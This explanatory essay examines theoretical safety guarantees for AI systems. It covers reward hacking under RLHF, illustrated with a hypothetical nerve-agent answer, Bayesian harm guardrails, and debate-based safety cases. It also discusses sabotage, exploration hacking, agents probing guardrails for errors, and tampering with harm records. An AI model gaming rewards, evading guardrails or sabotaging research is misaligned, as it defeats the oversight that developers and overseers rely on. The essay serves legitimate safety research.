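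Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, are more careful about how people should use their result. They prove that the learned policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n for n prompts, given a linear reward and data that increasingly cover its features. The theorem assumes access to the true rewards, so it doesn't cover learning them from people. Matching that rate with stochastic gradient training takes on the order of n⁴ steps, or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. They still conclude that the results "theoretically confirm" that RLHF can generalise from limited feedback, but they warn in the impact statement that applying the guarantees in safety-critical areas, without allowing for a wrong model of the reward, could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

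### One answer in 10,000

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, a refusal deserves 0.9 and working instructions deserve 0. The developer's data contain 9,999 refusals, which the reward model scores correctly at 0.9, and one set of working instructions in an odd style, which it scores at 1.

The reward model's average error is 0.0001, which is excellent by any ordinary standard. But a policy that maximises the learned reward without a penalty gives the instructions every time, and its average true reward is 0.

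More test data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because 0.0001 is already the true average error. A tight generalisation bound would only confirm that figure. The i.i.d. assumption fails here because the training itself, rather than the more usual outside change, moves the chatbot from answers that were common in the data to one that was rare.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, include this shift in their bound. They show that the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most

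coverage coefficient × √(mean squared error on the training data)

The coefficient grows as the policy gives more answers that were rare in training. In the example, the coefficient is 100 and the mean squared error is 0.0001, which has a square root of 0.01. The bound is therefore 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is the full range of the reward and equals the actual error.

Tang and colleagues limit their claim clearly. They say that they do not assume the reward model is accurate everywhere, and that developers typically cannot observe the training error in their formula, because it compares the model's scores with true rewards and the data contain only choices. Their bound also requires that every answer the new policy can give had some chance of appearing in the training data.

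### When low error guarantees low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a low average error but the policy trained on it has high regret. They measure regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

They define safety as a property of the data distribution. For a chosen error ε and regret L, a distribution is safe if, for every possible reward model with average error of at most ε on it, any policy that is optimal for that model has regret below L. Error is measured as a share of the range of true rewards. A single reward model that violates this condition makes the distribution unsafe, even if no real training run would ever produce it.

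The first theorem is positive. If the data give every action in every situation some probability, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. As the average error approaches zero, the reward model must become accurate even on the rarest action, and eventually its best policy is also good under the true reward. In a one-step problem with a single prompt, it is enough that

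ε < p · L / √2

where p is the probability of the rarest answer. For longer problems, other factors can lower this limit but not raise it. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, on the forum LessWrong, adds that the limit is tight to within a factor of √2.

In the nerve agent example, p is 0.0001. Keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.000007, and the reward model's error is 14 times that. Real chatbots are much further from the limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and no test could show that an average error is that small.

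The negative results hold for an ε fixed in advance. If some policy has regret of at least L, and its actions together make up less than a fraction ε of the data, the data distribution is unsafe. The proof constructs the reward model from the example, which is correct almost everywhere but assigns far too much reward to the bad policy's actions.

Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are 10,000 styles of harmful answer that do not overlap, such as different languages or, in Fluri's example, text with a cat emoji in place of every space. However the developer collects the data, at least one style makes up no more than 1/10,000 of it. If the permitted error is ε = 0.0001, a reward model can get that style completely wrong and still meet the limit.

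Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test, a set of linear inequalities, for whether a distribution is safe when training without a penalty. Computing the inequalities requires the true reward. Anyone who had that would not need to learn a reward model, so the test is mainly useful for theory and toy problems.

Penalising a policy for departing from the reference policy gives only limited protection. The positive theorem for penalised training guarantees only that the new policy has lower regret than the reference, provided the reward model's error is small enough and the reference policy is not already optimal. The negative theorem shows that, for any fixed penalty, the data distribution is unsafe if it contains the worst policy's actions rarely enough. A reward model can overrate those actions by enough to outweigh the penalty, with little effect on its average error because they are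 so rare.

The last theorem applies only to RLHF with comparisons and a KL penalty. Data sampled from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri expects real language models to meet this condition because they give nearly all their probability to a tiny fraction of possible answers. A developer who makes the reference policy less likely to give harmful answers also makes those answers rarer in the reward model's training data.

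These results describe the worst case, as Fluri makes clear, so they do not show how often RLHF goes wrong. Fluri adds that deep learning often does better, and that nobody yet knows how many real failures have this cause. In the summary, the mismatch is a potential explanation for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The results are described there as "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use, which seems about the right assessment.

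Experiments on a related question suggest that the failure is common but far from universal. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on imperfect rewards in small artificial environments. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. They also give a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. The imperfect rewards were random mixtures rather than networks trained on human choices, so the figure may not apply to chatbots.

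A proxy reward, learned or not, is unhackable if a policy change that raises it never lowers the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, on sufficiently large sets of policies, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite, according to a companion theorem.

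### Stronger penalties and pessimism

Theorists often rely on the KL penalty for coverage. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes only that the data cover policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, rather than every policy. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) similarly treats the penalty as ruling out policies far from the reference before learning begins.

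But *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL penalty is too weak. If the reference policy gives an answer with probability one in 10,000, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of only 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000. The paper adds a chi-squared penalty, which averages the ratio of the new probability to the old one without taking the logarithm, and is therefore 10,000 for the same policy. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make an answer about 22,000 times as likely as before, while the combined penalty limits the increase to about 11 times, up to a constant.

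The table applies each penalty separately to the nerve agent example. It shows how often the best penalised policy gives the harmful instructions.

| Learned reward of the instructions | Weight β | With KL penalty | With chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 69% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.12% |

The KL penalty works well in the first row, so a developer who chooses β carefully may never see the problem. It fails in the last row because the reward model overrates the instructions by a larger amount, though its average error is still only 0.0003. Tang and colleagues note that developers commonly cap the logarithm for each answer to keep training stable, which can weaken the penalty further. With a cap of 5, the penalty for always giving the instructions falls from 9.2β to 5β.

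The chi-squared penalty limits how often the policy gives a rare answer, whether that answer is harmful or brilliant. If the odd answer really deserved a reward of 1, the policy would give it just as rarely.

Huang and colleagues call their method the first practical, general-purpose one of its kind that is "provably robust to overoptimization". Their theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices, bounded rewards and a class of policies that contains the best penalised one (realisability again). Under these assumptions, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. This improves on theorems for methods without pessimism, which require the data to cover every candidate policy. The guarantee also means that the learned policy is never much worse than the reference policy, which is reassuring only if the reference policy was acceptable.

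The method is more practical than the number of comparisons the theorem requires, which grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 60 trillion comparisons, assuming rewards between 0 and 1, perfect coverage and constants set to 1. The largest training set in the experiments by Chittepu and colleagues had 72,000 samples. Measuring the complexity of the policy class more finely than by counting networks would reduce the figure, but for now the theorem is better evidence for the choice of penalty than for the safety of any particular chatbot.

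A developer can also build the caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on such a model did better without a KL penalty than with one. With an ordinary reward model, dropping the penalty led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the model's errors.

Pessimism requires some measure of what the reward model doesn't know, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a single score provides none. They propose a model that predicts a probability distribution over rewards, and derive the cautious score

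−β · ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over that distribution. If the model gives the odd answer a 90 percent chance of deserving 1 and a 10 percent chance of deserving 0, the ordinary average is 0.9, the same as for a refusal. With β = 0.1 the cautious score is 0.23, so the policy refuses. This works only if the model is uncertain about the right answers. A model that is sure the instructions deserve 1 still scores them at 1.

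*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes instead that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of known strength, which someone still has to establish. It optimizes for the worst true reward consistent with that correlation, and gives a theorem on when a gain in the learned reward is also a gain in the true one.

### Fresh data from the new policy

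The most direct fix is to ask people to compare answers that the new policy gives. Once the chatbot starts giving out nerve agent instructions, the next batch of comparisons contains many of them, and the reward model soon learns to score them low. Recent theoretical papers, including *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), analyse this kind of training. Huang and colleagues agree that fresh feedback reduces the problem, but say collecting it is costly and, in many settings, impractical.

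The amount of feedback needed to correct a reward model depends on how the model generalises. If it has overrated 1,000 styles of harmful answer and each correction fixes only one, the developer may need 1,000 rounds. If it learns from the first few corrections that content matters rather than style, a handful may be enough. Coverage theorems that treat each answer separately cannot distinguish these cases, which is probably one reason why results in practice look better than the theorems' worst case.

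Collecting fresh data also means running a policy that may be harmful. This does little damage when only paid reviewers read the outputs, but it matters when the feedback comes from the public. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including the slightly altered ones tried out to get feedback, to satisfy all of the harmlessness constraints. The paper's method has a guarantee that covers the whole period of data collection, whereas some constrained methods guarantee safety only for the final policy. Developers still have to choose constraints that capture the harms they care about.

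### Whether the preferences are the right target

In all the theorems about comparisons, the "true reward" is whatever function explains people's choices. Suppose reviewers prefer a confident answer about a drug dose to a hesitant one, and cannot tell that the confident answer is wrong by a factor of ten. The true reward is then higher for the confident answer. A policy that gives this answer has zero regret, and better coverage or more pessimism would only make the chatbot give the wrong dose more reliably. The same limit applies to human judges in debate.

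There may also be no single reward function that fits the reviewers' preferences. If a third of reviewers rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences can take such forms, a guarantee that requires coverage of only one policy is impossible, and they give a weaker result under a stronger coverage condition.

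Training on preferences can also make a model worse in ways the comparisons did not measure. The 2026 survey of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites experiments in which this training increased stereotypical bias and reduced privacy. Li, Yi and colleagues warn that the stability behind their guarantee means the policy will reproduce any social biases in the data.

Fluri and colleagues set such problems aside to study optimisation alone, and a commenter on the LessWrong summary objected that the problems were too important to leave out of the plans for future work. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) begins to address them by extending PAC learning from examples to requirements. A learner sees some of the requirements that stand in for what people want, each with its own loss and acceptable limit, and the theory concerns how many the learner must see to do well on the rest.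 The paper states that this "does not eliminate the need to specify meaningful requirements", and that any guarantee depends on how well the whole family of requirements represents the intended goal.

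## Bayesian convergence and the claim of safety by design

Training on a learned reward goes wrong when the developer relies on a single estimate that is wrong about rare answers. A Bayesian learner instead assigns a probability to each theory on a list and updates the probabilities as data arrive. Under certain conditions, the probability of the true theory approaches 1, and several proposals for AI that is safe by design build on this result.

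### How belief concentrates

A theory's prior is its probability before the data are seen, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1 percent, and each observation is twice as probable under that theory as under the alternatives. The odds in its favour start at 1 to 99 and double with each observation. After seven observations they are 128 to 99, so the true theory is more likely than not. After ten they are 1,024 to 99, which is a posterior of 91 percent.

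Observations sometimes favour a wrong theory, but on average they favour the true one, by an amount that the KL divergence measures. If the observations are independent, the accumulated evidence therefore eventually favours the true theory.

The result is very different if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose a drug causes a severe reaction in 3 percent of patients. The learner considers only two theories, a rate of 1 percent and a rate of 10 percent, and starts with equal belief in both. Of the first 500 patients, 15 have the reaction. That is about 119,000 times as probable under the 1 percent theory as under the 10 percent theory, so the learner becomes 99.999 percent sure of a rate that is a third of the true one. If the list had also included the true rate, with a prior of only 1 percent, its posterior would have reached 94 percent on the same data.

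The posterior does not reveal the problem because it only compares the listed theories with each other. A separate test of fit would, since at a rate of 1 percent, the chance of 15 or more reactions in 500 patients is about 1 in 5,000.

### A guardrail that gives weight to cautious theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses Bayesian posteriors over competing theories to decide when to block an AI agent's action. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that person is in the minority, so the guardrail gives extra weight to theories that predict harm.

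The first result assumes i.i.d. data. If the theories are distinct and countable, and the true one has a nonzero prior, its posterior converges to 1. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's prediction. After enough observations, this prediction is never below the true probability of harm.

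For example, suppose the true theory starts with a probability of 1 percent and gives an action a 20 percent chance of causing harm, while its only rival starts at 99 percent and gives the action a 1 percent chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its harm estimate gives 0.2 percent for the true theory and 0.99 percent for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate, which is far too low. After three observations that each favour the true theory two to one, the products are 1.5 and 0.93 percent, and the guardrail uses the correct estimate. The true theory's probability is still only 7.5 percent at that point, so the guardrail becomes safe well before it rates the true theory as the more likely one.

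The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, and a developer who doesn't know the true theory cannot tell whether the guardrail has reached that point. In the drug example, the guardrail would never reach it. It would settle on 1 percent and, with a limit of 2 percent, approve the drug.

The second result covers dependent data, such as observations that an agent's own actions influence. With such data, the posterior may never concentrate on the true hypothesis, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For a prior of 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the posterior has at least a 95 percent chance of never falling below 0.05 percent. Bengio and colleagues explain this by comparing 1 divided by the posterior to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. In this example, the price starts at 100. If it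 had more than a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 2,000, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.05 percent, a buyer could profit on average by waiting to sell at that price.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. Unlike the i.i.d. result, this guarantee holds from the first observation.

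But the guardrail may block nearly everything. In the example, any theory with a 0.05 percent share could block an action. If the true theory had a prior of one in a billion, α would have to be below one in 20 billion. The developer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, and so without knowing its prior.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem with ten arms and 1,024 possible theories, in which a reward above a threshold makes the bandit explode. For δ = 5 percent, the theorem requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

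Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10 percent chance of harm. Over 25 actions at that limit, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 percent.

### What more computation improves

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories, each with a probability close to its posterior probability. The other is a neural network that answers questions by approximating the average of all the theories' predictions. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, the system should report a 50 percent chance of harm instead of picking one explanation arbitrarily. This is an advantage over training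 methods that allow a network to settle on one explanation.

The paper calls this design "trustworthy and safe by design" and claims that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power, giving "hard safety guarantees asymptotically". These claims involve two kinds of convergence. With more data, the posterior approaches the truth, under the conditions of the 2024 theorems. With more computation, the network is supposed to approach the posterior for the data it already has. More computation cannot correct an error in that posterior. In the drug example, even an exact calculation would assign 99.999 percent probability to the wrong rate.

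Bengio and colleagues make this distinction themselves, and note that only more or better data would reduce the uncertainty in the posterior. For the second kind of convergence, they cite training objectives whose loss is zero exactly when the network gives the desired probabilities. This is a theorem about the best possible network, and it doesn't prove that training a large network gets close to it. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

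Bengio then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system. In LawZero's launch statement, he called the approach "not only powerful but also fundamentally safe". On its website, LawZero promises "strong safety guarantees" and reports a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

In July 2026 the organisation published a much more detailed argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes training data that distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X", so that the network learns to explain human statements without imitating them. Training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds any answer that the network predicts would raise the risk of a chosen harm by too much.

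The main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous network:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping all possible networks by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous networks within a group. After training, the share at each level of loss is at most C · R, so the average over all levels, which is the overall chance of getting a dangerous network, is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

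Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem follows by algebra once the limit on C is granted, and that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They argue that C should be small because training has no signal pointing towards dangerous networks, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if its guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of networks make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

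They present this figure only as an illustration and note that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the figure could be very different. A network that has wrongly learned that flattery is always harmless might make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake. If one network in a million has learned this, R is at least about one in a million. Mobileye's calculation for its sensors has the same weakness. An appendix to the 2026 paper acknowledges that the rarity of dangerous networks "can collapse" if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

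The table separates the claims about Scientist AI by what is supposed to bring them about.

| Claim | What brings it about | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior approaches the truth | More data | Theorem for i.i.d. data, if the truth has a prior above zero |
| The best possible network gives the exact posterior | Choice of training objective | Theorem for some objectives |
| The trained network approaches the posterior | More computation | Assumption |
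| The guarded system's risk falls to an acceptable level | More computation | Follows from the previous row if the guardrail would be adequate with the exact posterior |
| Training rarely produces a dangerous network | Limits on C and R | Theorem, but nobody has measured C or R |

The last of these limits is the same at every step of training, so more computation does not improve it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. That claim depends on the informal arguments about C and R, since the theorem does not establish that the chance is small. The release also accurately describes the argument as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

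### Guaranteed Safe AI and the ARIA programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-authored, sets out a broader research programme. A guaranteed safe system has three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

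"Quantitative guarantee" can mean a formal proof for all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes correct only as computation increases. These assurances differ greatly in strength. If the world model is right, a regulator can rely on a proof or a sound bound today, but can't tell how far an asymptotic estimate is from the correct value.

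Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for powerful AI because it assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs. A world model learned from data can have the same problem. If the data contain no extreme heat, a learned model of a power grid may be wrong about heatwaves, and a proof based on that model would be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for models that cover all relevant effects, represent uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability, and, where feasible, overestimate what could go wrong. These requirements are sensible, but somebody still has to show that a particular model meets them.

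David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, directed a programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have funded a team to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The selection process would more likely than not have ended without a successful team.

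Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026 (Ammann, 2026). It moves £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and has shifted the programme's focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As of May, the tools were fully funded, but some money for applications was unallocated. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

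The new plan relies less on learning for its guarantees. An AI system may search for a proof that a controller keeps a power grid stable, but a small, trusted program checks the result. If the AI searches badly, it fails to find a proof, but it cannot get a false proof past a sound checker. The checker takes the world model as given, however, so it cannot catch errors in the model. Ammann acknowledges that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them and monitors that check whether new observations fit the model. Such a monitor could have caught the mistake in the drug example.

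### Whether the premises hold

The most basic premise is realisability, which Bengio and colleagues state as a formal requirement that the class of theories contain a correct one. They defend it by allowing theories of any length, in natural language, mathematics or code, so that the class includes every known scientific model. This answers the worry that the class itself is too small, but a finite computer considers only a few theories. If the network never proposes the correct theory, it may do no better than if the class didn't contain that theory. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem how to work with partial theories, so that no single theory would have to describe the whole world correctly.

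Even when the learner's list of theories includes the true one, the prior can matter for a long time. Scientist AI's prior favours short theories, and each additional bit of length halves a theory's probability. If the true theory takes 100 more bits to write in one language than in another, a learner using the first language needs 100 more observations that favour the truth two to one. It gathers these quickly when such observations are common. But suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a million per observation, and a wrong theory that otherwise agrees with the truth puts it at one in a billion. The odds against the wrong theory then double only about once every 117,000 observations.

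*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed a more serious dependence on the choice of language in AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. With an unfortunate choice, the agent starts out nearly convinced that any departure from a particular policy will bring it zero reward forever, so it never departs and never finds out that it was wrong.

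An agent falls into this trap because it chooses its own data, whereas Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset. A cautious guardrail could still have a similar effect. If it gives weight to a theory that every unfamiliar action is catastrophic, it blocks the actions that would disprove the theory. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2024 that some simple theories might wrongly predict harm however much data the learner has, and suggested that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. They ask for a broad and neutral prior, but the 2025 paper says that the choice of language matters and that it remains open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough between theories.

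The next premise is that a neural network can approximate the posterior. The 2026 paper assumes that the share of deployment questions on which the network is noticeably wrong shrinks to zero as training continues. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve changes which questions the network gets, much as training a chatbot on a reward model changes the chatbot's answers. If the guardrail badly underestimates the harm of one proposed action in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 independent proposals has a 63 percent chance of finding such an error.

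Bengio and colleagues propose using wide safety margins and withholding answers when the error might be large. These measures help with ordinary mistakes, but an agent can search for mistakes larger than the margin. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 paper leaves adversarial questions out of its scope. The safety theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but it doesn't show that the predictor can reliably restrain another AI, which is one of LawZero's main proposed uses for it.

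Finally, somebody has to define harm. In the 2026 paper, the designers choose a harmful event and describe it in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because only the guardrail and the analysis use it, and because the posterior can cover several readings of an ambiguous description. This is a good argument for a predictor that doesn't pursue any outcome, but it is weaker when the guardrail supervises an agent that gains from any action the definition fails to cover.

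The 2024 paper also distinguishes harm from a record of harm. While the recording system works, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit the data equally well, so no amount of data can separate them. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories and can block an agent's first attempt to tamper with the records. But this works only if the true theory already counts tampering as harm.

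## Convergence of training in the UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case

A safety argument from the UK AI Security Institute works only if training brings a model close to the equilibrium of a game, much as a Bayesian guardrail works only if training brings its network close to the right probabilities. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given context) for a model that does AI research inside an AI company. They describe it as the first such sketch to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence, but they say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

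The debate safety case sketch uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" for an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. UK AISI's research agenda, from the same month, uses the term in a stronger sense, for proofs that a system will meet a specification if it gets enough data, training time and network capacity. The sketch's guarantee is better described as an argument, because several of its steps are unproven.

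### Training by debate

Suppose a model reports that a new training method halves a chatbot's error rate, and that checking the whole report would take a person weeks. In debate training, a second model attacks the report and the first defends it. Each exchange narrows the dispute until it reaches a question that a human judge can check in minutes, such as whether one file of test questions also appears in the training data. The winner gets the reward, and both models learn from many such debates. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy, because a false report has a flaw somewhere and the opponent can lead the judge to it.

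In the sketch, the company then runs the trained model in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time. The model does a week or two of human research and sends back a paper, and the operators reset the datacentre. (A separate copy gives advice but cannot run code.) The main worry is sabotage, such as faked data or a hidden bug that leads the company's researchers astray. A developer would have to defend four claims:

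1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The setting tolerates an error rate of ε.

The table shows what Buhl and colleagues offer for each. Much of it is evidence that a future developer would have to supply.

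| Claim | To be proved | To be measured | Conjectured or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reached equilibrium | Efficient players at equilibrium exist | Gains from training are shrinking | Exploration hacking is the main obstacle (evidence box blank); no known way to rule it out |
| Errors there are at most ε′ | Debate nearly matches an exhaustive debate | Accuracy of human and simulated judges | Small changes leave the answers intact (evidence box blank) |
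| Errors stay below ε in use | Nothing for neural networks | Retraining is set up correctly | Retraining keeps up with new situations |
| The setting tolerates ε | Only arithmetic on the number of errors | Operators follow the rules | Serious harm takes many bad actions |

### Obfuscated arguments and a corrected theorem

The claim about errors at equilibrium has the most mathematical support. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved that with ideal players, a judge with little time can reach correct answers to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But their proof assumes that the players have unlimited computing power.

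In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that experiments with human debaters had turned up a strategy that works against players with limited computational power. The strategy is to make an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. For example, a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. To win, the honest debater has to pick a range that does contain one, then the right part of that range, and so on. This amounts to factoring the number, which can be practically impossible even when testing whether it is prime is quick.

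*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, only estimates how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error. If she is wrong, she loses the same amount. A human judge rules on the last subclaim.

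Suppose Alice has hidden one false statement among ten and doesn't know which one it is. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice can't profit from this, because she knows no more than Bob about any particular statement. If she is instead honest and knows that all ten are true, she can pick one, say that 90 percent is too low, and collect a reward.

That reward may be too small. If the conclusion needs all ten statements, Bob can maintain that exactly one of them is false without saying which. He can then give each statement a probability of 90 percent, only ten points too low, while giving the conclusion 0 percent. The theorem therefore guarantees success only for honest arguments that are stable. An argument is stable if errors of at most a small amount e in the subclaims' probabilities put the conclusion's probability off by at most s · e, where s measures how sensitive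 the argument is. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has an s of 10. Alice loses on average if her argument is too sensitive, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because it makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it reward false answers.

The safety case cited this protocol as forthcoming, and the first published theorem contained a mistake. According to a July 2026 revision, the original definition of stability used the conditional probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, while the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim alone. The three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

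The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the result. Each paper has up to a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If that limit holds regardless of which other papers are wrong, the chance of a reversal is at most about 1 in 5,000. If it holds only for each paper taken alone, the errors can occur together, perhaps because the papers share a faulty dataset, and the chance of a reversal can be as high as 39 percent.

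Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it settled her problem. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), a forum summary of the paper, she wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods of this kind. A judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is recognising honest arguments that are long and delicate, and the stability condition excludes those, including any proof in which every step must be right. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading and expected it to change, but the 2026 revision kept it.

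### Why stability is hard to avoid

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that does better for the same class of problems. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or pursues a subclaim picked at random, with odds set by the rules. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her when no more than 49 do, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims are false, so Bob finds a false one more than a quarter of the time. The rules forbid arguments such as a claim that only 50 papers support her, because a single false subclaim could reverse the result and Bob might have to check all 50.

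Over a debate of d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/s^d. For s = 4 and five levels, that minimum is one debate in 1,024, so Bob needs about 3,100 debates to catch a false claim with 95 percent probability. An exhaustive check, with 99 subclaims at each level, would involve 9.5 billion final claims.

This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the 2025 theorem allows errors on a small share of questions. Under the 2025 rules, Bob's best strategy also depended on Alice's, but here honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier, though they don't prove that training will succeed.

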